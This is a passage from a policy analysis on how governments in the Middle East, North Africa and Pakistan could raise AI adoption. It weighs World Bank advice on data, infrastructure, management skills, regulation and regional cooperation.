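The World Bank wants governments to close the gaps in local data, workplace use and basic foundations at the same time. The formula partly supports this advice because its terms multiply. Doubling either adoption or the productivity gain raises the result from 0.6% to 1.2%, while doubling both raises it to 2.4%. But governments need not spend equally on all three gaps. Afghanistan needs electricity before a better language model, while in the Gulf the cheapest improvement may be training managers.

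| Measure | Limit it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Arabic, Persian and Urdu datasets | Models that lack local language and knowledge | Good evidence of lower accuracy in dialects, little on the effect on growth |
| Small, task-specific tools | Weak connections and scarce expertise | Promising trials in health and education, mostly outside the region |
| Digital and technical training | Few workers able to adapt and maintain AI | Clear shortages, mixed results from training programmes |
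| Reliable power and broadband | Little or no access | Strong evidence of wider economic benefits |
| More competition and less favouritism towards state companies | Firms with little reason to adopt AI | Good general evidence, little about AI |
| Clear and predictable rules | Firms' and users' uncertainty | Mostly argument |
| Shared computing and coordinated rules | Small countries' high costs | Plausible savings, few results so far |

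Basic infrastructure has the strongest case because it would be useful even if AI disappointed. Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen found that, before generative AI, the arrival of fast internet cables in Africa raised employment in connected areas, including among less educated workers.

Better management may be as important as technical skills for using AI at work. When Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile factories free management consulting in a randomised trial, productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The factories learned to track faults, stock and machine maintenance. A firm that keeps such records also has the data it would need for AI.

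The Bank is more specific about technical training in Pakistan. *Pakistan's Digital Talent Falls Short of Rising Demand, World Bank Warns* (Faisal, 2026) describes another World Bank report, on digital skills, which finds that university courses are too theoretical and that employers increasingly want experienced specialists in fields such as AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity. The Bank recommends internships and a single national skills framework. Internships would give students the practice their courses lack, which a framework would not, though it could help coordinate the many ministries and provincial bodies involved. Better training may also increase emigration unless local employers can offer suitable jobs.

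According to La Presse de Tunisie, the Bank holds that a lack of rules slows the spread of AI, and that regulation itself does not. That position is firmer than the evidence for it. It is plausible in medicine and banking, where managers may refuse to use a tool if they don't know who is liable for its mistakes. But rules can also be slow, costly or badly written, and the Emirates reached very high AI use by 2025 without a comprehensive AI law. The Bank's more modest recommendation, to make rules clear and predictable rather than add more, is easier to defend.

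Governments can also increase AI use directly by adopting it in the schools, hospitals and tax offices they run. The World Bank lists using AI to improve public services as one of governments' three essential roles, along with building the foundations and setting rules. A ministry that orders a good Urdu or Moroccan Arabic system pays for data that private firms could later use, if the contract allows sharing. The World Bank also advises governments to make sure their systems work with several providers, so that they can switch if prices rise or foreign sanctions cut off a service.

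Regional cooperation could lower costs, but it is the hardest measure to put into practice. The Economic Research Forum proposes a voluntary agreement among a few willing governments. In its first two years, they would publish comparable data on AI and jobs, recognise some of each other's qualifications, and test ways to retrain freelancers and informal workers. They would also run two or three projects that combine money from richer countries with training institutions and firms in poorer ones. Starting this small is sensible because the governments could judge the projects by how many people found work before spending more. A shared Arabic dataset would be another good early project, since it needs no pipeline or shipping route and every contributing country could use all of it.
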